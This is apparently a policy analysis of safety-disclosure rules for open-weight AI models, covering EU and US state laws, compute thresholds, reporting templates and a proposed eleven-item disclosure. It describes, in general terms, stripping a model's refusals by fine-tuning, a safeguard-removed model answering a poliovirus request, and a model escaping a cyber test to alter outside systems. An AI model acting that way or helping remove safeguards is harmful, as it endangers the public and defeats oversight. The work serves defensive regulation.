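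The deadline suits open-weight models because the report is due by the time the weights go public. The content requirements are much weaker. The report does not have to include a tampering evaluation, the number of questions in a test or the safeguards active during it. A large developer might satisfy the wording with "We tested for biological and cyber risks under our framework and found them acceptable", which outsiders could not check. A knowingly false summary would break the law, but the developer has a defense if its mistake was reasonable and made in good faith. It can also redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

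The definition of catastrophic risk lets developers disregard dangerous information that people could easily get elsewhere, but only from a source other than a general AI model. This limits a common argument for open releases, since a developer can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's open model already gives the same information. OpenAI relied partly on such a comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss. A developer could still argue that its own model would not "materially contribute" to the harm.

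### Differences between the states

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Open-weight developers may learn of few such incidents because they can't see how people use their models. One category of incident, unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, seems unlikely to apply to a model whose licence allows anyone to modify it. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that the model caused.

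Illinois is the only state that requires annual independent audits, starting in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance, not the model's safety, but a good auditor could check claims about the developer's process that outsiders can't, such as whether it completed its tests before the release.

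From 2027, Illinois will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement identifying themselves. This partly solves the problem of finding out who has a duty to report, which researchers also faced when they counted unreported clinical trials. But the list will name only companies, not their models, and it will leave out any company that doesn't file because it wrongly believes it is exempt.

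Each state's attorney general enforces its law. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report, but would face no such penalty for failing to publish it.

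Hosting platforms have no comparable duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Hugging Face could therefore host a large frontier model that has no transparency report without breaking that law.

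### China and the American voluntary review

China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The first two versions, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance that described risks and recommended measures but set no penalties. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are binding, but they concern services offered to the public in China. They exclude organisations that develop a model without offering such a service, so publishing weights alone doesn't appear to trigger them. Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek do have duties under the measures for the public chatbots they run.

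The US federal government has a voluntary review process for AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers show their models to the government, so the public doesn't necessarily learn anything from the review.

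MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models. The administration has released so little about the programme that this is hard to confirm. The government does test some open models. For example, a federal agency helped assess Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. But an agency that chooses which models to test could skip one that a review of all advanced models would cover.

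### Models that fall below the thresholds

Computing power is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. The state laws would not require a transparency report for such a model, even if they required one for a less capable model trained with more computing power.

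Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections may be too high if they rest on public estimates of training compute, because Kaplan says such estimates typically overstate the compute used to train Claude models.

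Open-weight models are even more likely to fall below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per token of text for each parameter the model uses to process that token. The table uses this estimate to show how much training text the developers of four models would each need to reach the two thresholds.

| Model | Parameters used at a time | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ (states) |
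|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 3,270 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about a third of the European threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which puts it above the European threshold but well below the American one. gpt-oss-120b would have reached even the European threshold only if OpenAI had trained it on about 20 times as much text as Meta used for Llama.

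K3.1 Pro would have passed the European threshold if Moonshot trained it on about as much text as Meta used, which is likely for such a large model. It would have needed about ten times as much text to pass the American one. These figures may be too low, because the rule leaves out some of the computing power developers now use to have models practise tasks and generate training data. Unless that extra computing was very large, K3.1 Pro falls under European law as a model with systemic risk, but Moonshot does not have to report on it in any of the three states.

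The revenue test would exclude few of the biggest companies. Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI all earn far more than $500 million a year. It is less clear whether younger companies such as Moonshot exceed that threshold. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, whose revenue might count because the laws include affiliates. Revenue matters only once a company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

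The territorial tests exclude almost no developers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That includes a Chinese company whose weights people in Chicago can download, though an American state might not be able to collect a fine from such a company.

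Outsiders often can't tell which models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has replaced its compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with one based on revenue, which is easier to check for a listed company. But the compute threshold still determines which models count as frontier models.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, including its thresholds. It must consider input from the open-source community and whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

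The European Commission can already designate a model based on its capabilities, which offers a way to cover capable models trained with little compute. Designation would work best before release, while the developer can still change its plans, but the Commission may not learn how capable such a model is until people have downloaded it.

### Arguments over exempting open models

Supporters of lighter rules for open models emphasise competition and research. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the American exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They argued that open models let entrepreneurs adapt AI cheaply to specialised uses. MacCarthy agrees, and he opposes a general ban on open models. But the campaign mainly responded to proposals for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models,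 and he thinks it went too far if it also exempted open models from safety review.

MacCarthy argues for including open models because their ordinary use carries the same kinds of risk as closed models. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's error and altered another company's systems. In August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from the testing it would otherwise do. The comparison is persuasive because the company and the type of model are the same and only the method of release differs.

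Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not that its answer was correct or told the researcher anything new. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is true, but the developer of a closed model controls the fine-tuning service and can refuse a customer.

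The objection is much weaker against disclosure than against a duty to build in safeguards. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards, the public has more reason to want to know what the model can do without them.

Another objection, from the journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, is that weights spread worldwide within minutes and an American ban on models that fail a review would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, and a ban could reach both. He accepts that foreign companies and data centres are harder to control, and suggests cooperation with China. This problem is smaller for a disclosure rule, because a foreign developer that wants American customers may prefer publishing a report to losing access to a platform.

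The case for an exemption is strongest for small groups whose models are far behind the frontier. They may have no legal staff, and their releases add little risk. An exemption based on size or capability would cover them without exempting a company such as Meta or Alibaba.

### Compliance so far

It is too early to calculate compliance rates for these laws, as researchers have done for clinical trials. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine AI providers only since August. California's law has applied for less than a year. Paskov and colleagues' review included models released in the California law's first four months but did not measure compliance with the law.

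Late or missing model reports will remain difficult to count in Europe because the reports are confidential and only the AI Office can tell which ones are late or missing. In California, anyone can look for a transparency report on a developer's website, but nobody publishes a list of the models that need one. The state's annual reports, which begin in 2027, must summarise critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but no provision requires an agency to count missing transparency reports.

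The table sets out the main release-time duties of open-weight developers. The European penalties apply to both kinds of model.

| Law | Who must comply | What they disclose | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, exempt open models | Providers of open-source general-purpose models without systemic risk | Summary of training content | By release | The public | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
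| EU AI Act, systemic risk (Code of Practice) | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission | Framework and full model report | By release, with up to 15 more business days for the full report | AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | Same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts; also a framework and risk summaries if revenue exceeds $500 million | By release | The public | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
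| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | By release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, with the framework and an annual audit from 2028 | By release, with the audit report within 30 days of receipt | The public | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |

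## What a safety disclosure should contain

Current laws largely let developers decide what a public safety disclosure contains. Several groups have written more specific templates, but developers don't have to use them.

### Existing templates

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the model card so that people choosing between models could compare them on ethics and fairness as well as performance. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the original format's nine sections, which cover basic details of the model, its intended use, the data used to train and test it, how the developer measured performance, the results, factors that could affect those results, ethical issues, and any other warnings or advice.

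Outsiders can check some of what a developer discloses. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the details section of a model card includes the version, the release date, the responsible parties and how to contact them. Outsiders can easily check whether a contact email address works. The ethics section covers the risks the developer foresaw and how it reduced them. A developer could fill that section with "We considered misuse and took steps to prevent it", which nobody could show to be false.

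STREAM, the checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, is much more precise. A report can get half or full credit on each of its 28 criteria. For half credit on thresholds, a developer states whether a test score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it also states what range of scores would be such evidence and whether it chose that range before running the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting.

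McCaslin and colleagues also ask specific questions, such as what expertise the test's question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the test's answers, rather than just whether a report describes how the test was developed. Most responses could therefore be checked and found false. But STREAM covers only one kind of test in one area of risk, and a developer that made no attempt to bypass a model's safeguards can still get full credit by explaining why.

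Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, for instance, or stated which results would have overturned its conclusion. All three authors also helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. Still, these were among the most detailed reports of their time, so a rule would probably have to require these details explicitly.

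Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) has a separate checklist for open releases. It recommends filtering training data, testing whether someone could fine-tune the model for misuse, inviting outside evaluators and releasing in stages. Most of its recommendations use "can", "could" or "should" and set no amounts or deadlines, so a developer could truthfully claim to have followed the checklist after running either one test or fifty.

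The guidance also gives no level of risk at which a developer should keep the weights private. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang noted in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report on a 2024 workshop, that nobody had yet set out such thresholds. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that this was still true for open-weight models.

The eleven items below combine parts of these templates with the evidence from medicine. This combination is new, and no developer or regulator has tried it. The list is much shorter than STREAM because the teams that ran the two largest trials of reporting checklists both recommended focusing on fewer items.

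### How a hash and a timestamped deposit work

Downloaders need to know that a disclosure describes the files they have, so it should include a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a code of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different one. The method is designed to make it impractical to create a second file with the same code.

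The developer publishes the hash of the weights with the test results, and anyone who downloads the weights can recalculate it. Large models come in many files, so the developer hashes each file and then hashes the list of hashes. At one gigabyte a second, hashing 1.5 terabytes of weights takes about 25 minutes.

A hash identifies an exact file but cannot be used to measure how similar two models are. People often compress weights to run them on cheaper hardware, and the compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically to the original.

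A test plan also needs a reliable date. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of language models, notes that a hash proves a document has not changed since it was hashed, but not when it was hashed. The study relied on its code repository's history for the dates, which shows the first plan at 22:41 on 12 August and the first data at 23:58. A team that controls its own repository could backdate an entry, so an outside registry is better.

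The developer would follow four steps:

1. Finish the plan and calculate its hash.
2. Send the plan, or only the hash, to an outside registry, which publishes it with the time of receipt.
3. Run the final tests.
4. Publish the plan with the weights, so that anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the registry's copy.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives readers similar instructions for checking its five plans. Depositing only the hash keeps the plan secret until release, which suits a developer that wants to hide its next model from rivals. But a developer could deposit ten plans and later open only the one that fits its results. The registry should therefore list every deposit under the developer's name, and the developer should have to open every plan it deposited for the model it releases.

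A timestamp on a test plan also cannot show whether the developer had already tried the tests on a nearly finished version of the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoided this problem by depositing its plan in March 2026 and then testing six models that came out later. A developer usually cannot avoid testing its own model early, so its plan should list those tests. An auditor could compare that list with the test logs.

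### The model and the test plan

Square brackets mark what the developer fills in.

| Item | What the developer states | Check that could show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | "[Company, country] publishes [model, version]. The hash of its weights is [code]. We trained it from [scratch, or base model and its hash]." | Look up the company, recalculate the hash and test whether the weights resemble another model's |
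| 2. Plan | "On [date] we deposited with [registry] a plan listing every test, the tampering methods and the score at which we would hold back the weights. Final testing began on [date]. We later changed [detail, date, reason]." | Compare the registry's date with the test logs, and the plan with the results |

A disclosure should identify the developer in a strict format, because researchers using the older European clinical trial register had to merge different spellings of company names by hand. It should also name the base model, because many uploads are modified copies. Researchers can sometimes infer the base model from the weights, but a determined uploader can defeat their methods.

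Readers can detect outcome switching only if they have a dated plan to compare the results with. The plan needs to be specific, since medical researchers who register a vague outcome can choose its definition later. For each test, an AI developer should fix the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring, the tampering budget and when testers will stop. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, counts every audit a team starts, including unfinished ones. Otherwise, the team could abandon an audit that was going badly and leave it out.

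Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) requires its researchers to log each change to the plan for their experiments with a reason, and any unlogged change voids the plan. Readers of a safety disclosure could treat results under a voided plan as exploratory. The medical evidence is much weaker on whether a plan improves the research itself.

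### Test results and safeguards

| Item | What the developer states | Check that could show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Results | "On [test, version, number of questions] the released model scored [number, 95% interval]. After [tampering method, data, steps, cost] it scored [number, 95% interval]. We started [number] runs and list them all." | Repeat the tests on the weights and compare the list of runs with the plan and logs |
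| 4. Data filtering | "We removed [amount and share] of the text on [subject] from [training stage], using [method and computing power]", or "We removed nothing" | Compare with the training records, and test what the model knows about the subject |
| 5. Durability | "The model refused [share] of [list of requests] as released, and [share] after [steps] of training on [data], in the worst of [number] runs." | Repeat the training and count the refusals |
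| 6. Marginal risk | "On [date], with the same tests and tampering budget, [named models and versions] scored [numbers]. Human experts scored [number]." | Run the same tests on the named models |

The strongest support for requiring disclosures to report results as numbers comes from medicine. Trial sponsors left out statistics more often when a result was not significant, and some European summaries described outcomes only in vague prose.

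The exact version of the test also matters. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later ran the harder format they recommend, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of the first result could have concluded that the newer model had not improved.

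A safety disclosure should include tests that found something dangerous, which a safety team may be tempted to leave out. In medicine, by contrast, results that show no effect tend to go unpublished because they disappoint researchers and sponsors. The disclosure should also include tampering attempts that failed, because these show how hard the team tried.

None of the medical studies concerns anything like data filtering. The closest evidence comes from a trial of the ARRIVE checklist, in which authors readily added facts they could look up after an experiment, such as how they housed their animals. Developers can also look up how much text they filtered out, but only someone with access to the training records can fully check the figure.

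The wording on the durability of safeguards is based on experiments in which small changes to an attack reversed the result. Medicine has no equivalent, because patients can't modify a drug the way users can retrain a model. Tse and colleagues list many other ways to weaken a safeguard, including editing the weights directly, deleting some of them or merging two models. They also report that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. Developers should therefore test whether safeguards survive training on harmless data as well as hostile data.

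Trial registries require sponsors to name the comparison treatment, but none of the registry studies measured the effect of this requirement. For AI, the main danger is a comparison that is true but uninformative, as in Google's report, which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores for six tests and found that the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A human score also gives readers a baseline that stays the same across models, which is useful because McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model can look acceptable beside the last while the absolute danger grows.

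### The decision and the release

| Item | What the developer states | Check that could show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Decision | "[Name or role] approved the release on [date], [number] days after receiving the results. The threshold was [score] and the highest result was [score]. [Roles] disagreed because [reason]." | Compare the scores with the plan and the results, and have an auditor read the minutes |
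| 8. Outside testers | "[Organisation] tested [version] from [date] to [date], using [the weights, or an interface with safeguards on or off]. We paid it [amount] and [could or could not] block publication. We adopted [number] of its [number] recommendations." | Ask the organisation |
| 9. Staged release | "On [date] we gave [group] access to [interface or weights]. We found [problems] and changed [details] before the next stage on [date]." | Compare with testers' accounts and the platform's upload record |

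STREAM already covers how long the safety team had to consider the results, because some developers have allowed only hours or days. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers also document the safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices.

A disclosure should state both the model's score and the threshold it had to meet, so that readers can compare them instead of relying on an executive's signature. Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in nearly every operation, but deaths and complications barely changed. An executive could likewise sign a release form without reading the results. A developer could still choose a lax threshold, but the choice would be public.

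Industry-funded medical research reaches favourable conclusions more often than other research, which supports disclosing who paid the outside testers. The testers' access to the model matters just as much, because a tester with only a chat interface can't fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues argue that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states. The Canadian government also recommends, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that evaluators state which uses of a model their results are meant to inform.

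The medical studies do not show whether publishing a staged-release history changes anything, because none of them compared sponsors that published their sequence of drug-testing phases with sponsors that did not. The disclosure includes this history because it takes almost no effort to report and shows how long outsiders had to find problems before the release became irreversible.

### After the release

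| Item | What the developer states | Check that could show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Re-testing and contact | "We will repeat the tests before publishing new weights if we change [training data, method, architecture or tools]. We will also repeat them within [days] if anyone shows that this model can score above [threshold]. Report problems to [address]. We reply within [days]." | Look for new tests with the next release, and send a message and count the days |
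| 11. Withheld material | "We withheld [description and length] because [reason]. We deposited it with [organisation] on [date]. Its hash is [code]." | Ask the organisation to confirm the contents and recalculate the hash |

Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing after each of the changes listed in item 10, and also when the type of release changes, for example if a developer publishes the weights of a model it had only hosted. A higher score needs to trigger re-testing because people keep improving open models after release. For the same reason, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers of open models to predict performance 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with 3 to 6 months for other models.

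A safety disclosure should include a contact address that somebody monitors. In medicine, most clinical trial sponsors posted their missing results soon after the FDA wrote to them, but universities lost track of trials when professors moved or retired. The address should therefore belong to a role rather than to the person who ran the tests.

A safety disclosure should list any documents the developer has withheld, so that outsiders can tell them from documents that are simply missing. US clinical trial law offers a useful model. Sponsors certify certain delays in advance, which lets outsiders distinguish them from missed deadlines. Medical research also shows the problem with having no such list. Some researchers accused of switching the outcomes they had planned to report referred to a fuller plan that readers could not see.

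### One model, two disclosures

Suppose an invented company, Harbour Models, releases an invented model called Tern-2. The table shows how it could fill in three of the items.

| Item | Box-ticking version | Auditable version |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Plan | "We planned our evaluations in advance and set a threshold of 65%." | "On 1 March 2027 we deposited a plan with registry R (hash 7c1e…). Final testing began on 8 March. The plan lists four tests. In the main one, the model answers 200 multiple-choice virology questions once each, and a refusal counts as wrong. We would hold back the weights if any tampered version answered 130 or more correctly (65%). We have not changed the plan." |
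| 3. Results | "Tern-2 scored only 38% in virology, far below our threshold." | "As released, Tern-2 answered 76 of the 200 questions correctly (38%) and refused 88. We tried four times to remove its refusals, each time planning 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. This took 180 processor-hours and cost about $540. One attempt crashed. The other three versions answered 104, 118 and 121 correctly. The best score is 60.5% (95% interval 54% to 67%). Results for the other three tests are attached." |
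| 11. Withheld material | "We withheld less than 5% of our documentation for security reasons." | "We withheld 190 of the 200 questions and all 5,000 fine-tuning examples, because they would help someone repeat the attack or train a model to pass the test. We deposited both with safety institute S on 20 March (hash 41b9…). Its signed statement confirms the contents and reports that its own run of our best tampered version scored 119." |

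Every statement in the box-ticking column could be true, and each contains a number. But the 38% score is misleading because it counts each refusal as a question the model couldn't answer. Tern-2 answered 112 questions and got 68% of them right. The box-ticking plan also doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the released model or a tampered version, so the company can choose whichever comparison looks better.

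The auditable version shows that the best tampered score falls below the threshold, but its interval includes 65%, so another 200 questions of the same kind might have put Tern-2 above the threshold. A reader could reasonably argue that the company should have run more questions before publishing the weights. That argument requires the number of questions, the threshold and the tampered score, but the box-ticking version gives only a threshold.

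Outsiders can't rerun the exact test because the company withheld most of the questions. They can instead remove the model's refusals on their own and use a public virology test, or rely on the institute's score of 119.

### Disclosure and attackers

Some details in a safety report would help someone misuse the model, such as the examples used to remove its refusals, the prompts that worked best, and test questions that reveal a step in making a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact such a question with a sample that blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leaves the type of task, the length of the answer and the difficulty. Barrett and colleagues also accept that developers can leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

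Deciding what to disclose is harder when the score itself is hazardous. If a developer announces that its model beats human experts at virology once someone removes the refusals, it also tells malicious people which model to download. The developer of a closed model might reasonably withhold the score. But anyone can run a similar test on open weights after release, so the score would be unlikely to stay secret. If a score seems too dangerous to publish, that is also a good reason not to release the weights.

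If a danger comes to light after release, the developer can no longer keep the weights private. It could share the score privately with a safety institute and publish it after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, to give defenders time to prepare.

Developers could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. A rule could prevent this by listing facts that a developer may never withhold from its disclosure at release, such as the date of the plan, the number of tests, the thresholds, whether any result crossed them, and the tampering budget. Publishing that an attack cost $540 helps attackers slightly by showing that it is cheap, but they can already find toolkits for such attacks. A hospital choosing a model also learns from the figure that the model's safeguards are weak.

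An institute that stores deposited attack instructions from many developers becomes a target for theft. For the most sensitive files, the institute could inspect them on the developer's premises and keep only a hash. If anyone later needed to see the files, the institute could use the hash to check whether the developer had altered them, but the developer could still lose them.

### Small developers and proportionate testing

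Filling in all eleven items would be a lot to ask of a university group with one modest model. European law already has a principle for such cases, proportionality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI testing. The article, published in *Science*, came out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office. Mougan and several co-authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity.

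Under this principle, a regulator can require a test only if the requirement meets three conditions:

- **Suitable.** The test gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect changes in ability, relevant to a specific danger and scientifically sound.
- **Necessary.** No other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- **Balanced.** The burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. A regulator should weigh it against the developer's size and the way it releases the model.

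Mougan and colleagues also consider how far a developer's constraints are its own doing. A company that left only three days for testing would have little basis for objecting that the tests took too long.

They advise starting with cheap tests in which failure is informative, and give the example of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In the cheapest, HonestCyberEval, testers show the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's work and requires testers to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has many more tasks and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval and ask for the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

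Mougan and colleagues, who discuss testing rather than disclosure, call weighing information against burden an open challenge and give no formula for it. Running tests is usually a larger burden than disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A system of tiers should therefore reduce the tests that small developers must run more than the facts they must report.

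The table applies this idea to the eleven items. Every developer would begin with a cheap screening test in each area of danger, run after a basic attempt to remove the model's refusals. Otherwise, a capable model that refused every question would look harmless.

| Screening result | Items required | Further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly fails in every area | 1, 10 and 11, plus the screening scores | None |
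| Does not clearly fail in every area, but trails the best open model by more than 10 percentage points in each | All except 8 | One serious tampering method in each area of concern |
| Within 10 points of the best open model, or ahead of it, in an area it does not clearly fail | All | Several tampering methods, and outside testers with access to the weights |

The 10-point margin is only illustrative. Tse and colleagues also propose three levels of scrutiny, but they compare models with the best closed models. Any relative cut-off becomes more lenient over time, because a model with the same abilities falls further behind as the best models improve. A regulator would also need a fixed limit, such as a score that puts a model under the highest level of scrutiny however other models perform.

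A small group that reached the top tier might be unable to afford the tests. That would be a reason to subsidise the tests rather than skip them, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Casper and colleagues note that tampering takes so much computing that such tests are especially difficult to run on thousands of models, and they call for shared infrastructure.

Disclosure standards could require much less for most modified copies. If the original developer has reported what its model can do after tampering, light fine-tuning for legal work or a minority language adds little that the report does not cover. Whoever releases the copy could identify themselves, give the hashes of the new weights and the base model, and state how much training they did and on what data. They would need to run new tests only if their training used more computing power than the original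 tampering evaluation or added material on a dangerous subject.

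## Who checks disclosures and what a breach costs

A precise disclosure restrains a developer only if someone checks it and can penalize a breach. Hosting platforms, large customers, regulators, independent auditors and public trackers could all do some of the checking or penalizing. They differ in what they can withhold from a developer and in how easily a developer can avoid them.

### Hosting platforms

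Most releases pass through a hosting platform before they reach the public, and the platform can refuse to publish them. Hugging Face makes little use of this power to require documentation. Its *Building a model card* states that the cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends describing limitations, biases and ethical considerations, but doesn't include safety tests. A button on the upload page fills the card with placeholders, so a developer can easily publish a risk section with no information in it.

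*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. About 75% had some safety content, but the researchers searched for keywords, so a vague warning could count. Within this group, the number of downloads had almost no relationship to how much safety documentation a model had. Demand from users therefore seems unlikely to produce good disclosures without a rule.

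Hugging Face also lets developers turn on gating for a model. Users must then share their username and email address with the developer before they can download the files, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. By default, Hugging Face approves every user who agrees, so the developer gets a list of downloaders but doesn't screen them. Anyone who downloads the files can also upload an ungated copy.

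Hugging Face is stricter about some kinds of content. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' archived copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove models and suspend accounts.

Hugging Face has enforced its policies unevenly. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests by AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the platform produced fake nudes without testers having to bypass safeguards. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models built to make pornographic images of celebrities, which the platform's policy forbids. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that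 the company left similar models of Joe Biden online. None of these cases concerns safety disclosures, but they suggest that a platform could adopt a disclosure rule and apply it as loosely as medical journals applied CONSORT.

Software can apply simple rules more consistently. Hugging Face already works with a security company that scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The Chinese platform GitCode checks documentation too. Under its *Pre-release Status* rules, a model stays in "pre-release" if its description has fewer than 200 words or is just the default template. A developer could pass by writing 200 words about installation. A better check would confirm that every required item has an entry, recalculate the hash of the weights and look up the test plan in the registry.

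People would still have to read some disclosures. The expert check at *BMJ Open* took 87 minutes for eight items, so eleven items might take two hours. At that rate, reading the disclosures of the 500 most downloaded models would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one full-time employee's year. Hugging Face could probably afford that, though repeating the developers' tests would cost far more.

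Srikumar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that platforms could review documentation before an upload. They also raised two objections: developers revise models often, and a platform that reviews uploads might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral host. Checking only that the documentation is complete largely avoids the second problem, because the platform doesn't judge whether an entry is true. It could leave that to a regulator or an auditor.

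If only one platform checked disclosures, it might lose uploads to competitors such as ModelScope, which calls itself China's largest and most active open-model community. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, so it would have a conflict of interest when checking Alibaba's Qwen models. A law requiring every large host to check disclosures would reduce both problems, at least in countries that passed it.

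### What modified copies leave out

Platforms host modified copies of models as well as originals, and information about the original often doesn't reach the copies. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured this for use restrictions, such as a licence term that bans surveillance. They collected records of 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions through up to ten rounds of modification.

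The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 rounds. The fitted curve implies that about 59% still showed it after one round, 35% after two and 12% after four.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public records whether a restriction applied. This was possible for 38% of models after one round. The share rose above half at some points in the next three rounds, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. Most failures came from missing licence information.

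The losses after seven rounds of modification affect few users, since only 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). Losses in the first round, or when someone builds a model into an application, are more serious. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) looked separately at licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, and found that they survived only 4.2% of the time.

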